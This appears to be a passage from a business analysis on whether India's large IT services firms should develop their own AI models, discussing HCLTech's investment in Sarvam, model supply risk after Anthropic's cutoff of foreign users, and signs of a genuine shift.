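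Several people thought the critics were wrong to blame IT firms. Kris Gopalakrishnan, another Infosys founder, shared a post against blaming IT services companies for failing to produce a rival to ChatGPT, and thanked its writer for "the right perspective" (*Infosys Co-Founder Backs View on Why India Has Not Produced a ChatGPT*). The start-up founder Vijay Thirumalai credited the industry with helping to create India's middle class (Business Today, *Blaming Infosys, TCS, Zoho for India's AI gap is lazy*, 2026). Chinmay Singh, who founded the AI company iWish.ai, blamed Indian bureaucracy instead (Business Today, *Blaming Infosys, Murthy, Nandan is misplaced*, 2026).

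Much of this argument conflates whether India needs its own models with whether its big IT companies should build them. India may well need its own models for security of supply, as Raghavan and Malhotra believe, but TCS or Infosys may still not be the right company to train them. The IndiaAI Mission has mostly acted as though they are not, by supporting start-ups and universities. Rohit Tandon, who leads Deloitte's AI practice in the United States, goes further in Business Standard's *India's IT giants face identity crisis as AI disrupts traditional biz model* (2026). He does not expect the big Indian companies "in their current shape and form" to be at the forefront of AI, and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic drove the change in America rather than Microsoft, Oracle or SAP.

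Tandon's example is also somewhat encouraging for HCLTech. Microsoft funded the company that created ChatGPT, so an established company badly suited to research can still gain from it by backing the right developer early.

If Nilekani is right that models will become a commodity, the Sarvam shares are a poor investment, because cheap, interchangeable models would leave Sarvam with little profit. HCLTech's services business would do well, since its clients would have more money left for engineering. If he is wrong and model developers keep most of the profit, companies that only install models will earn less, and a stake in a successful developer would offset some of that loss. The investment is therefore partly insurance for HCLTech, but only if Sarvam is one of the developers that succeed.

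The weak point in Nilekani's position is the supply of models. The US ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users barely a day after TCS announced that it would give Claude to 50,000 employees. HFS Research's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms* (2026) concluded that Indian companies needed open-source alternatives and systems that could switch quickly between models. Following that advice would address the most urgent danger at a small fraction of the cost of training a model. But India would still depend on foreign developers for the next generation of open-weight models, so the national argument will continue even if every IT company follows the advice.

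### Signs of a real shift

More investment would be the easiest sign to see that Indian IT firms are moving into model development. Sarvam will need money for its trillion-parameter model, and HCLTech could buy more shares in the next round. That would show some confidence, though a company may also invest more to protect what it has already spent. If TCS or Infosys bought a stake in any model developer, that would be stronger evidence of a change across the industry, because neither has an earlier investment to protect.

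Research staff would be better evidence of a move into model development than money. TCS wants at least 1% of its employees, or about 5,900 people, to work in small teams that build AI systems alongside clients, but these are skilled deployment jobs. A company serious about developing models would hire perhaps 100 to 200 people who had trained them before, give them a fixed supply of GPUs, and release results that outsiders could test. HCLTech could also show a shift by publishing research jointly with Sarvam, or by reporting how many of its "SLM builders" have trained a model that a client now uses.

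The hardest test is whether clients pay for the models. Krithivasan told analysts in July that many of TCS's AI projects last only one or two quarters, after which the company has to win new ones. Services income usually works this way, whereas the owner of a popular model is paid each time a client uses it. In October, TCS reported annualised AI revenue of $3.1 billion, based on its latest quarter. If 5% of that came from licences and tokens for models TCS owned, it would be $155 million, more than thirty times Sarvam's revenue in the year before HCLTech invested. None of the five companies reports how much revenue it gets from licences and tokens for its own models.
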